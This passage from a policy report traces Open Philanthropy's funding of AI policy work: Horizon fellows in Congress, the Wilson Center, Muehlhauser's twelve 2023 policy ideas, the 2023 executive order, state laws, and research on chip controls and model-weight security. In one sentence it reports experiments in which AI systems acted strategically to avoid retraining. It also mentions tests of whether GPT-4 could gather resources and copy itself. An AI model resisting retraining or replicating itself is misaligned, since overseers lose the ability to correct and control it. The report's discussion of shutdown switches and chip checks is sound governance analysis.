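Politico's article was mainly about Horizon. Open Philanthropy funded the salaries of more than a dozen people working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring AI developers to have a license, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

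Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has particular policy interests. He also thought they should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on matters that might benefit their backers. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser was one of its four board members at the time. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He suspected Horizon was being used to hide who was paying.

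Other critics objected more to the focus of the work than to its funding. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows and think tanks would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative dangers and away from bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. She also expected licensing to protect the few companies that could afford it, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or steer them to particular offices. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy but did not answer when Politico asked how much of its funding Open Philanthropy still provided. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the organization had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while it was paying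 them. He called the suggestion of a financial motive "misguided". Moskovitz said he would put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pay for fellows in Congress.

The financial charge is the weaker one. Levine argued that rules on the most advanced models would cost the largest companies most and leave smaller ones unrestricted. Several experts disputed that, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners". Anyone promoting licensing to enrich Anthropic would have been promoting a policy that one of its founders had publicly rejected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did favor licensing, but Open Philanthropy's 2017 payment to OpenAI was a grant that gave Open Philanthropy no shares.

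The objection about viewpoint is harder to dismiss. According to Politico, a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also welcomed "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview, and Horizon later dropped the passage about shared interests. Even if Zwetsloot is right that nobody screened the applicants, the invitation may have affected who applied. Congress has long accepted privately paid staff from other fellowships, but that precedent doesn't show that a funder with strong views on a pending subject should pay for staff who work on it.

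Horizon's rule is to refuse money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. That is sensible for most donors, but Open Philanthropy's head of AI governance had by then published a list of favored policies, and a funder can support both those policies and the fellowship without connecting them. The disclosure Skaggs requested would help offices decide for themselves, but it would also have to cover the donors behind the 2024 gifts.

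Politico did not establish that a fellow had written any AI provision, though an Open Philanthropy web page told prospective fellows that they would be "drafting legislation". Heinrich's office said that his fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's fellow dealt mainly with biotechnology, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow with the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

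### The Wilson Center and Horizon compared

Open Philanthropy paid both the Wilson Center and Horizon to bring technical knowledge to Congress and federal agencies, which makes them the best pair for comparing an old institution with a new one. The Wilson Center taught existing staff, while Horizon placed new people in those offices.

| | Wilson Center's AI program | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Age at the first grant | 50 years | Not yet a legal entity |
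| Size of known support | $3.6 million, 2018 to 2022 | About $14.8 million, 2022 and 2023 |
| Output | Seminars and courses for serving staff | Full-time fellows for one or two years |
| First sign of influence | No decision publicly traced to it | Fellows in four Senate offices by October 2023 |
| Survival | Parent institution cut to five posts in 2025 | Still recruiting, with about $20 million in assets |

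The difference in size partly reflects the cost of the two methods. The Wilson Center's last grant was about $1 million a year, enough to pay the base salaries of nine Horizon fellows. The center could reach many more staffers with that money, but each got a few sessions, while an office with a Horizon fellow had someone to ask every day. The public entries do not include the number of people who took the courses, so the cost per person cannot be calculated.

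Horizon was quicker to put people close to decisions, and it began at a better time. The Wilson Center's seminars started four years before ChatGPT, when few congressional offices wanted help with AI, but nearly all of them wanted it when Horizon's first fellows were in place. The clearest early result Zwetsloot offered was unrelated to AI. One fellow helped run the health department's program of free COVID home tests and masks, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its fellow permanently, which is better evidence of usefulness than praise from the office would be.

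Contrary to expectation, the long-established Wilson Center proved less secure than the newer Horizon. Congress chartered the center in 1968, but in March 2025 President Trump ordered it to shrink to the minimum the law requires. Within weeks Elon Musk's government efficiency team arrived, and about 130 staff went on leave, according to a New York Times report summarized in Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk's task force shuts down DC think tank Wilson Center*. High North News' *Research Institute Wilson Center Shuts Down After Executive Order* reported that five people would remain: a president, two federal employees and two researchers on fellowships. Later that year, E&E News' *Think tank reorients after Trump squeeze* described a much smaller center planning its future. Horizon spent $5.2 million in the latest year Grantable covers, and its assets would last nearly four years at that rate without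 another gift.

One case cannot show that older institutions are riskier. The Wilson Center closed because of its tie to the federal government, and CNAS, Carnegie and CSIS have no federal charter. But RAND gets most of its revenue from federal agencies, and a new organization with one private donor also depends heavily on a single source of money. Even after the Wilson Center closed, staffers who had taken its course kept what they had learned.

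Other differences have nothing to do with age. Open Philanthropy already knew Zwetsloot through CSET and directly helped set up his program, so Horizon had help that most new organizations never get. The grants database omits groups that Open Philanthropy turned down or that closed before anyone noticed them, which makes new organizations look safer than they are. A fairer test would compare offices that had a fellow with similar offices that applied unsuccessfully, but nobody seems to have published such a study.

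The two kinds of organization also depend on each other. Horizon has placed fellows at RAND and CSET, and RAND used part of Matheny's discretionary money for its own technology policy training program. When a Horizon fellow at RAND briefs a senator's staff, the staff may have agreed to the meeting because of RAND's reputation, while Horizon may have found the fellow and paid the salary.

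## The turn to US policy after 2022 and the twelve ideas of 2023

In December 2020, Muehlhauser said that he had no list of policy goals he was confident in. A little over two years later, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) listed goals that he thought would probably reduce the risk from AI. His only explanation for the change was "Much has changed since then."

OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, a month before the post, and Muehlhauser wrote that many people were now asking him for policy ideas. The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* gives a short chronology of Washington's interest: Senator Josh Hawley set out principles for regulating AI in June 2023, President Biden issued an executive order in October, and a bipartisan group of four senators hosted nine forums on AI late that year.

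Berger and Oehlsen later gave a fuller explanation, noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had said that preventing an AI catastrophe should be a global priority, like avoiding nuclear war. They also pointed to experiments in which AI systems had begun to misbehave, for example by acting strategically to avoid retraining. But most of this happened after April 2023, so it explains the organization's position in 2025 better than it explains the list.

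In 2020 Muehlhauser had feared that American and European rules would push AI development toward countries with lower safety standards. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. He wrote in his footnotes that the controls on the machines helped "preserve a unified supply chain" to which governments could later attach safety measures. If developers everywhere need chips from the same few suppliers, they cannot easily avoid a rule by moving to another country. He also expected other countries to join an effective American policy, as had happened with the chip controls.

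He cared more about being able to slow AI during the most dangerous period than about slowing it in 2023, and thought most of his twelve ideas would help make that possible. This partly addresses his earlier worry about goals that might backfire, because a government can leave an emergency power unused, though it can also use the power badly.

### Counting the grants

The grants had begun to change before ChatGPT appeared. The table covers AI awards to eight American institutions: CSET, CNAS, CSIS, Carnegie, the Wilson Center, RAND, IAPS and Horizon. It lists each award in full under the year it was made, even if the money had to last three years. It excludes RAND's $10 million for testing models and its biosecurity gift, neither of which was mainly for AI policy. It also excludes university projects, the Institute for Progress (whose money came from another budget) and awards without a known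 year. Horizon's figures are rounded.

| Year | Awards | To CSET | To the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | $55.0 million | None |
| 2020 | 5 | None | $1.1 million |
| 2021 | 4 | $46.9 million | $0.4 million |
| 2022 | 4 | None | $10.7 million |
| 2023 | 3 | None | $27.8 million |
| 2024 | 4 | None | $11.3 million |
| 2025 | 4 | None | $22.8 million |

The $6 million gift to RAND for its Technology and Security Policy Center came after July 2024 and belongs in one of the last two rows. The 2025 figure includes the renewed CNAS grant of $8,324,325, which Good Ventures' *Grants Database* dates to June 2025.

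These institutions received more money in the three years before 2022 (about $103 million) than in the four years from 2022 to 2025 (about $79 million, including the undated RAND gift). By this measure, the turn was a change in who received the money. CSET received nearly all of the money before 2022 and no new award afterward, while the total for the other seven rose about fiftyfold from $1.5 million. At least three of the four awards in 2022 came before ChatGPT's release, so the release cannot explain the start of the increase, though it may explain some of the jump in 2023.

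Open Philanthropy's overall growth accounts for only a little of this. Its report *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* said that annual giving had nearly doubled in two years, to more than $750 million. An outside count, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, found that spending on technical AI safety was meanwhile falling from its 2022 peak, and totaled $28 million in 2024. Of that, 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. Several of the twelve ideas depend on such tests.

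The table covers only eight recipients, so it understates the total. Open Philanthropy also gave $552,500 to the Foundation for American Innovation for "AI Safety Policy Advocacy". The word "advocacy" in a grant's title is a sign of the change, since the early grants to think tanks had paid for seminars, planning and working groups. An undated list of Open Philanthropy's grants also includes $1,610,178 for SeedAI, a Washington nonprofit, and $240,597 to the Institute for Security and Technology for an initiative on AI chip export controls.

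### The caveats

Muehlhauser wrote that the opinions in his list were his own, not those of Open Philanthropy or of Anthropic, where he was an unpaid board member and held no shares. He had not invented any of the ideas, and to his knowledge nobody had worked one out in enough detail for a government to adopt it immediately. He thought that none had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might do more harm than good. He also said that the post explained too little of his reasoning to convince anyone, and that it should not convince anyone.

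The day after publication, Muehlhauser added a paragraph saying that the United States usually over-regulates and that most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation. He made an exception for AI because half the experts thought there was a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. On the EA Forum he wrote "50% of the experts", while on Open Philanthropy's website he limited the claim to experts who had answered the survey. The limit matters because people who worry about a technology may be more willing to answer questions about its dangers.

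Muehlhauser called himself more agnostic about the likelihood and form of the risk from AI than a recent op-ed in TIME. He evidently meant the one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute Muehlhauser used to run, who had called for a worldwide halt to large training runs.

The list is hard to separate from Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser led its grantmaking on AI governance, and the post appeared on its website. The post ended with a form for people with skills, contacts or money who wanted to develop or advocate the ideas, and some of his colleagues could read the answers. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) shared the list with the economics blog's readers that month, with a note that Muehlhauser was not speaking for Open Philanthropy "in any official capacity". The note was accurate, but a think tank hoping for a grant would still have read the list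 carefully.

### Twelve ideas

Four of the ideas concern chips and models. The first is *software export controls*, which would restrict the export of the most capable AI models to anyone, not only to rival states. Muehlhauser suggested defining these "frontier" models by their abilities or, more simply, by the computing power used to train them, such as the amount $1 billion could buy in 2023. He also wanted some limits on access through an API, which lets customers send questions to a model that stays on the company's computers. A customer can collect enough answers this way to train a smaller model that performs nearly as well. These limits would be hard to enforce, because a customer copying a model may send much the same questions as one using it for ordinary work.

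*Security features on advanced chips* could show whether the chips' owners are obeying export controls, monitor how the chips are used without revealing trade secrets, limit how they are connected, or even shut them down remotely. Companies could add some of these features to chips already in use by updating the chips' built-in software. Features built into the silicon of future chips would be harder to tamper with.

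*Tracking advanced chips and licensing large clusters* would let the government know who has enough computing power to train a frontier model. Muehlhauser thought this was a precondition for many of the other ideas, since a developer with undeclared chips could evade the other rules. *Licensing frontier models* would require a developer to get permission before building one. He wrote that information security rules would be hard to carry out without a license system, presumably because an inspector must first know which companies are training such models.

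Four more ideas would govern how developers behave. *Information security rules* would require cyber, physical and personnel protections during training as well as after it, so that nobody steals a dangerous model before its developer has finished it. *Testing and evaluation rules* would include some testing by an independent auditor. As an example, Muehlhauser cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4, for which the Alignment Research Center had tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. Open Philanthropy had given the center $1.25 million in November 2022.

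*Incident reporting* would work as it does in aviation, where regulators learn from near misses as well as crashes. Many reports could stay confidential. *Developer liability* rules would clarify when a company must pay for physical or financial harm, including harm from careless security and from actions a model takes on its own. Because liability gives companies a reason to keep quiet about dangers, they may report near misses honestly only if the reports are confidential.

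Three of the ideas would provide money or remove a legal obstacle. The government could *fund alignment research*, along with work on how models function internally and how to evaluate them. Muehlhauser warned that a vaguely described program might speed up AI progress and widen the gap between what AI can do and what people can control. That same month, Good Ventures listed a grant of about $5 million to the National Science Foundation for a similar program, on safe learning systems. The government could also *fund defensive security research* to make models harder to steal. Muehlhauser thought that even a broad program would help. An *antitrust safe harbor* would assure rival developers that they may cooperate on safety and security without facing a lawsuit for collusion. He wanted it to be narrow enough not to protect ordinary collusion.

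The last idea is a *means of rapid shutdown* for large clusters and training runs. Muehlhauser had in mind a power switch with no network connection, so that an intruder could not disable it remotely. He believed most data centers had no such switch, and cited a report that the lack of one worsened the fire that destroyed a data center in Strasbourg. Remote shutdown through the chips would be faster across many sites, but a cyberattack could interfere with it.

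In footnotes, he also explained why he had left several popular proposals off the list. A year earlier he had weakly favored government subsidies for semiconductor factories and AI research. By April 2023 he weakly expected them to do harm, because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner and leave less time to prepare. He guessed that a national research cloud, which would give scientists public computing power, would be unhelpful because it would let more people train dangerous models. He had not prioritized rules that only slowed AI, such as a ban on training with copyrighted text. He thought the world needed global regulation but had seen no proposal that he expected to be both feasible and effective. The footnotes show his reasoning better than the list does, because in them he weighs opposing effects and says which way he leans.

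### The 2023 executive order and RAND's part in it

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its strongest provisions relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. A company training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations had to tell the government about the training, the results of its safety tests, and how it protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

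The order defined such a cluster partly by its theoretical speed of 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, reaching the model threshold takes 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or a little under twelve days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so it would actually take a few weeks or more. The two thresholds therefore applied to the same companies, and a developer that failed to report its model might still have to report its cluster.

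These rules resembled four of Muehlhauser's ideas (those on clusters, frontier models, security and testing) but required less. Companies had to tell the government what they were doing but did not need its permission.

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped write the reporting requirements. RAND confirmed that its president, Jason Matheny, and Jeff Alstott, the scientist who had circulated the licensing plan that spring, had been involved in drafting them and other parts of the order. It described this as part of its job of informing policymakers with research. Open Philanthropy made the larger of its two gifts to RAND that year in the same month as the order, and Good Ventures says Muehlhauser recommended the gift.

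RAND's confirmation makes this the best-documented link between a grantee and a federal AI rule in 2023, but it doesn't show how much difference the grantee made. Ben Buchanan, by then a White House adviser on AI, already thought computing power was central, so officials might have written similar rules without RAND. The public grant entries also don't show that Open Philanthropy's money paid for the drafting. Muehlhauser's ideas came from other people, so his list may resemble the order only because he and RAND's staff had read the same proposals.

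President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The 10^26 threshold remained in use in California, where the legislature adopted it to define a frontier model.

### Where the ideas stand in late 2026

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places most of its duties on developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Associated Press reported on 29 September 2026 that leading technology companies had signed a White House accord to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it.

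| Idea | 2023 executive order (revoked) | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software export controls | None | A January 2025 rule covered the weights of some unpublished models; the Commerce Department abandoned it that May |
| Security features on chips | None | Not in either state law; Congress has considered location checks for exported chips |
| Tracking chips, licensing clusters | Owners reported large clusters | The order's reporting duty has ended |
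| Licensing frontier models | Developers reported training, with no license | New York requires registration; neither state requires a license |
| Information security | Developers reported how they protected weights | California developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights |
| Testing and evaluation | Developers reported test results | California developers must publish risk assessments; the accord adds a voluntary outside auditor |
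| Alignment research funding | No dedicated fund | Not a duty under either state law |
| Defensive security research | A trial of AI for finding flaws in government software | Not a duty under either state law |
| Antitrust safe harbor | None | Not in either state law |
| Incident reporting | No general duty for frontier models | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; New York: 72 hours |
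| Developer liability | None | Existing tort law applies to most harm |
| Rapid shutdown | None | Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have required it |

Of the twelve ideas, incident reporting has done best, followed by testing and information security. Legislators have mostly required companies to disclose what they do, and have not restricted what they may build. This gives governments some of the knowledge Muehlhauser wanted them to have, but none of the control. For example, a California developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak security plan and following it.

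The executive branch may have gone further without a statute. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, described American policy in mid-2026 as "a licensing regime by executive fiat", sometimes strict and sometimes lax (Leicht, in *The Flood*). If he is right, federal officials now have some of the power Muehlhauser wanted, but without the published thresholds and procedures a licensing law would normally contain.

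In mid-2026, as Leicht recounts, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, nearly 300 pages long. It would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI, made them easier to enforce, and strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, as the industry had long asked.

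Prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked the override and ignored the safety provisions. Leicht attributes the opposition to two choices by the groups. They are holding out for a better deal, which they expect because public concern about AI is rising, and they have joined a broad alliance against overriding state law. The alliance includes labor unions and child safety campaigners, most of whom would not accept an override in exchange for frontier AI rules. Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it was unlikely to pass anyway, but he worries that other politicians will now hesitate to propose such a bargain.

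The draft would have put several of the ideas on Muehlhauser's list into effect nationwide, but someone who agreed with all twelve could reasonably have opposed it if they expected the states to do more.

### Objections to the list

Licensing drew the most criticism. Deborah Raji and Anthropic's Jack Clark had both warned that it would favor a few companies. One reply is that a high threshold exempts small companies. In April 2023 no company was publicly known to have spent $1 billion on training a single model, so Muehlhauser's example might have covered nobody at first. There is also good reason to exempt smaller training runs, because a license that cost $10 million to obtain would add 10% to the cost of a $100 million run but only 1% to that of a $1 billion run.

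That advantage shrinks over time if the threshold is an amount of computing power. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, computing power that cost $1 billion in 2023 would cost $250 million in 2028, and companies a quarter of the size would need licenses. A legislature can raise the threshold as prices fall, but models below the new threshold may by then have some dangerous abilities. An official who decides that a model is too risky can also delay it for months, whatever the fee, and a large company can bear a delay more easily than a small one. The antitrust safe harbor adds to the concern because it would mostly benefit companies big enough to be invited to cooperate. The objection therefore holds in part even with a high threshold. Requiring every developer above the threshold to pass the same tests would leave officials less room to favor anyone.

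Another objection is that the list treats AI as a national security problem, which favors secrecy and rivalry over public debate. One reason Muehlhauser gave for four of the ideas was to limit model "proliferation", a term from nuclear arms control. The 2023 order then used a defense law, partly because the president already had that power. Critics like Raji also object that this framing leaves out other problems, above all bias and privacy.

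Muehlhauser's version is less nationalistic than the objection suggests. His export controls would apply to everyone, and he had come to doubt subsidies meant to boost the American industry. Incident reporting, liability and independent testing are ordinary tools of safety regulation in fields such as aviation and medicine. But a government could use his proposals for other purposes. Officials who can shut down chips remotely in an emergency could also do so in a trade dispute, and a register of every large cluster would be useful to an administration that only wanted to win an AI race. Danzig's warning about superiority, which Open Philanthropy had endorsed when it founded CSET, applies here too.

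It is also fair to complain that the post was too brief, since private work on policy goals had already failed to win over doubters by 2021. Muehlhauser published his conclusions with few of the arguments for them, and readers had to trust his statement that the ideas had received "far more scrutiny than is presented here". Open Philanthropy later invited proposals to develop and vet policies "in enough detail that they can be debated and implemented by policymakers", which the list had not done.

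### The 2025 statement

Berger and Oehlsen's essay of October 2025 has more authority than the list because they wrote it as the organization's leaders. Klemin (2025) presented it and a companion piece as the month's highlight in the funder's newsletter, *Open Philanthropy Update*. Berger and Oehlsen want regulation to be "proportionate to the risks posed" and often find proposals aimed at smaller harms too restrictive. They also say governments can and should use many policy levers "right now" against catastrophic risks. In 2015, by contrast, the staff thought it premature to argue for any regulation.

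Like Berger and Oehlsen, Muehlhauser thought that the United States over-regulates and that AI's worst risks justify an exception. But the measures in the 2025 essay are milder than those in his list. Besides SB 53, Berger and Oehlsen cite the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bipartisan federal bill, and they value outside audits, evaluations and work on securing models. The essay does not include licenses, controls on exporting models or shutdown switches.

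They do not say whether the organization ever favored licensing or has since decided against it. They may think disclosure rules are enough for now, or they may doubt that licensing can pass. The political explanation is plausible because they want to keep AI safety bipartisan, and licensing had become an easy target for opponents of regulation. Either way, the 2025 essay alone would give an applicant a more modest picture of the funder's ambitions than the 2023 list would.

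In one respect the essay moves toward the national security framing. Berger and Oehlsen think it "very important" for democracies to keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries, whereas Muehlhauser had expected that policies to boost American AI would probably do harm. Both positions can be right if a country keeps its lead by limiting what rivals can buy rather than by speeding up its own work. But Berger and Oehlsen do not say which method they prefer, and keeping the lead by going faster would use up some of the time that Muehlhauser wanted to gain.

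SB 53 shows how hard it is for a funder to support only the policies it believes in. Besides imposing safety duties, the law creates a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power for research. CalCompute is a state version of the research cloud that Muehlhauser had guessed would be unhelpful.

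## AI chips and the security of AI models as policy subjects

Several of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas work only if a government knows who has advanced AI chips. Open Philanthropy's grantees had started studying chips well before he published the list, and their work later influenced some of the most disputed American decisions about AI but failed to influence others.

### Why chips and not data or talent

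Training an AI model requires data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, or *compute*. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares these four inputs and the finished model as places where a government could intervene. Its 19 authors included staff of OpenAI and of GovAI, an Open Philanthropy grantee.

| | Easy to detect | Easy to deny to someone | Easy to measure | Few suppliers |
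|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Developers train the most advanced models on thousands of specialized chips in large data centers, which use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers of the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. Whoever holds the chips can disconnect them to cut off a user, and a chip in use by one person is unavailable to others. A published algorithm is harder to control because anyone can copy it, and the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. Officials can also count chips and look up their speed, but nobody has a good measure of a researcher's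 talent.

Very few companies supply AI chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making advanced chips to other companies' designs. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Nvidia designs over 90% of the graphics chips in data centers.

Sastry and colleagues thought governments could use compute to see what developers are doing, for example through a registry of chips, and could steer computing power toward beneficial projects. They thought governments could also use compute to enforce rules, for example by limiting how many chips can be linked together or by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run.

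Governments regulate most industries by restricting harmful uses of a product, but the authors argued that this would not be enough for AI. One copy of a model runs on few chips, so officials would struggle to find every copy, especially after a theft. A harmful output, such as a design for a new pathogen, can also spread far beyond the place where the model runs.

The paper conceded that controlling compute is a poor way to govern small, specialized models, some of which may be dangerous. Better algorithms will also let developers do more with the same chips, and controls give people reasons to smuggle chips or build their own. The paper also raised concerns about privacy and the concentration of power, and recommended leaving small-scale computing unregulated. Its authors disagreed about which of the measures were desirable. Their disagreement fits the theory's appeal to a funder unsure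 of its goals, because a government that knows who has the chips is better able to carry out whichever policy it later chooses.

### What CSET found in the supply chain

Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, gave policymakers a detailed map of how chips are made and by whom. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. Engineers design the chip, using special software to arrange billions of tiny switches called transistors. They often license ready-made parts of the design.
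2. A furnace forms a cylinder of silicon, which a manufacturer slices into thin discs called wafers.
3. A factory, or *fab*, builds the chips on the wafer one layer at a time. Machines add a film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive substance, shine light through a patterned plate, carve the pattern into the film and flatten the surface. A chip may have dozens of layers.
4. Another plant cuts up the wafer, tests the chips and encloses them in protective cases.
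5. Distributors and manufacturers put the finished chips into servers, phones, cars and other products.

Making a single chip can take more than 1,000 steps and involve 70 or more border crossings. Khan and colleagues estimated each country's share of the main segments of the supply chain, based mostly on 2019 data and on where companies have their headquarters. The allies in the table are Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Europe.

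| Segment | Share of total value | United States | Allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 29.8% | 47% | 45% | 5% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 59% | 7% |
| Tools for fabs | 14.9% | 44% | About 54% | 1% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | 28% | 54% | 14% |
| Design software | 1.5% | 96% | About 3% | Under 1% |
| All segments | 100% | 39% | 53% | 6% |

A segment's value is a poor measure of how much power it confers. Design software accounts for only 1.5% of the total value, but nobody can design a modern chip without it. Khan and colleagues used the term *chokepoints* for items that advanced chips required and only the United States and its allies made.

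A companion paper, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021), proposed that the United States and its allies use the chokepoints by denying China the most advanced machines, along with some materials and software, so that China would have to keep importing its best chips. China was giving its chip industry about $15 billion a year in subsidies. Of an initial $12.7 billion, 65% had gone to fabs and only 8% to tools and materials, so even successful Chinese fabs would need foreign machines.

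Khan recommended limiting controls on the chips themselves to particular users and uses, such as the Chinese military and AI surveillance. He thought that allies should "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses". Broad or one-sided controls could hurt American companies and encourage China to replace them. After the United States restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, the revenue of the top American chip companies fell by a median of 4 to 9%, and Huawei began switching to suppliers elsewhere. Khan also suggested offering to relax the stricter controls if China gave up its subsidies.

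Open Philanthropy paid for this work in that its founding grant was CSET's main source of money in January 2021. It did not commission the papers, and the grant's stated purpose did not commit CSET to export controls.

### How fast the demand for compute grew

Khan's case for chips as a strategic good depended partly on how much AI would need them. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper by Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and others, gave the best-known answer by estimating the computing power used to train more than 100 notable AI systems since the 1950s. This computing power doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, in line with improvements in chips, and about every six months afterward. From late 2015, large companies also trained some models with 10 to 100 times more computing power than the others.

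At the faster rate, training compute grows 32-fold in 30 months. If the price of computing halves over the same period, developers must spend 16 times as much on their largest models, which only a few companies can afford for long. The trend supports the argument that a regulator would need to watch only a handful of frontier developers. A fixed legal threshold also becomes outdated faster than it would from falling prices alone, since successors to a model trained with a hundredth of the threshold compute exceed the threshold in a little over three years.

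Open Philanthropy's call for governance proposals lists the 2022 paper, alongside the CSET report and the CNAS report on chips, as an example of research such grants "could fund". The listing shows approval of the paper, but not that Open Philanthropy paid for it. Open Philanthropy's later heavy funding of Epoch AI, which Sevilla went on to lead, is not evidence of that either.

### Checks built into the chips

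Export controls apply at the point of sale and do little once a smuggler has the chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, therefore proposes building some of the enforcement into the chip. It describes two kinds of check, both meant mainly for specialized chips in data centers.

The first is *verification*. A protected part of the chip records a fact about the chip's work, such as how many operations a training run used, and signs it with a secret key. A regulator can trust the signed statement without seeing the developer's code or data. The second is an *operating license*, similar to a software license key. A security module on the chip checks for a valid key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and stops the chip from working if the key has expired. The regulator could refuse to renew the license of a chip it knows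 was smuggled.

The same kind of secret key could be used to check a chip's location. A server at a known place sends a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second. If the reply arrives after 10 thousandths of a second, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Someone can add delay to make a chip look farther away but cannot make it look closer, unless they steal the key and install it in a device nearer the server.

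Much of this technology already exists. iPhones use similar features to block unauthorized applications, and Google uses them to check that chips in its data centers have not been compromised. But ordinary commercial versions are not designed to resist a well-equipped attacker with physical access to the chip, which an owner trying to evade an export rule would have. Aarne, Fist and Withers suggested starting with software updates to the chips, then making tampering visible to inspectors, and only later trying to make it impossible.

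They estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years of technical work. Secured chips would then take about four more years to become widespread. If work had begun when the report came out, secured chips would have become widespread between mid-2029 and early 2032.

As an incentive, the paper proposed that the Commerce Department promise companies easier access to export markets if their chips had the required features. It also recommended a federal working group on the subject and public prizes for finding flaws.

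There is good but indirect evidence that Open Philanthropy funded the report, which CNAS (2024) released jointly with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Open Philanthropy's first large grant to CNAS, for AI policy in general, covered the period when the report was written, but the report's summary does not name a funder. CNAS has thanked Open Philanthropy for its "generous support" of another report, on global compute. Others now fund this research too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) developed the idea for ARIA, a British government research agency.

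### Protecting model weights from theft

Controls on chips are much less useful if a rival can steal the models trained on them. A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training, and running the model takes far less computing power than training it. Sastry and colleagues mention hacking and spying by insiders as ways to steal a model, and note that criminals and hostile states are hard to monitor and have less to fear from legal penalties.

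The standard treatment of the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, which RAND published in May 2024. They identified 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer and judged which attackers could probably use each. They sorted attackers into five categories: amateurs, skilled individual hackers, organized criminal groups, capable states in their ordinary operations, and the most capable states in their few top-priority operations. An attack that is out of reach for an amateur may be routine for an intelligence agency, so a developer can usefully assess the security of its weights only against a particular category of attacker.

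*Securing AI Model Weights* then sets out five security levels, each meant to stop attackers up to the matching category. The lower levels mostly require ordinary good practice, such as limiting which employees can reach the weights. The highest would require measures that did not yet exist in 2024 and probably help from national security agencies. Lawmakers can use these levels to require protection that suits a model's danger without listing every technical measure, since such a list would soon go out of date. California's SB 53 instead lets each developer choose its own standard.

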